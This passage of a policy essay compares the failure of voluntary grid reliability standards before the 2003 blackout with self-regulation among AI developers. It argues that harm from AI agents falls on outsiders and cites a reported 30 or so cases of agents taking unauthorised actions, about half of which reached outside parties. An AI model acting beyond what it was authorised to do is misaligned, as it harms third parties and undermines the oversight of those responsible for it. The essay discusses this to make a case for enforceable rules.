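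Voluntary standards did not ensure compliance, however. The Task Force found that the Ohio utility had broken the existing rules on 14 August 2003, for example by failing to return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a major line. NERC had been asking for enforceable standards since the late 1990s, but Congress acted only after the blackout.

Peer pressure should be weaker among AI companies than it was among utilities. A utility that neglected its duties endangered neighbours who knew it and could complain, and it could lose its own supply in the same blackout. The harm from AI agents often falls on outsiders. TechRadar reported that four AI developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and that about half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations listed in the article was training or evaluating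 an agent at the time, so they had no place in any agreement among developers.
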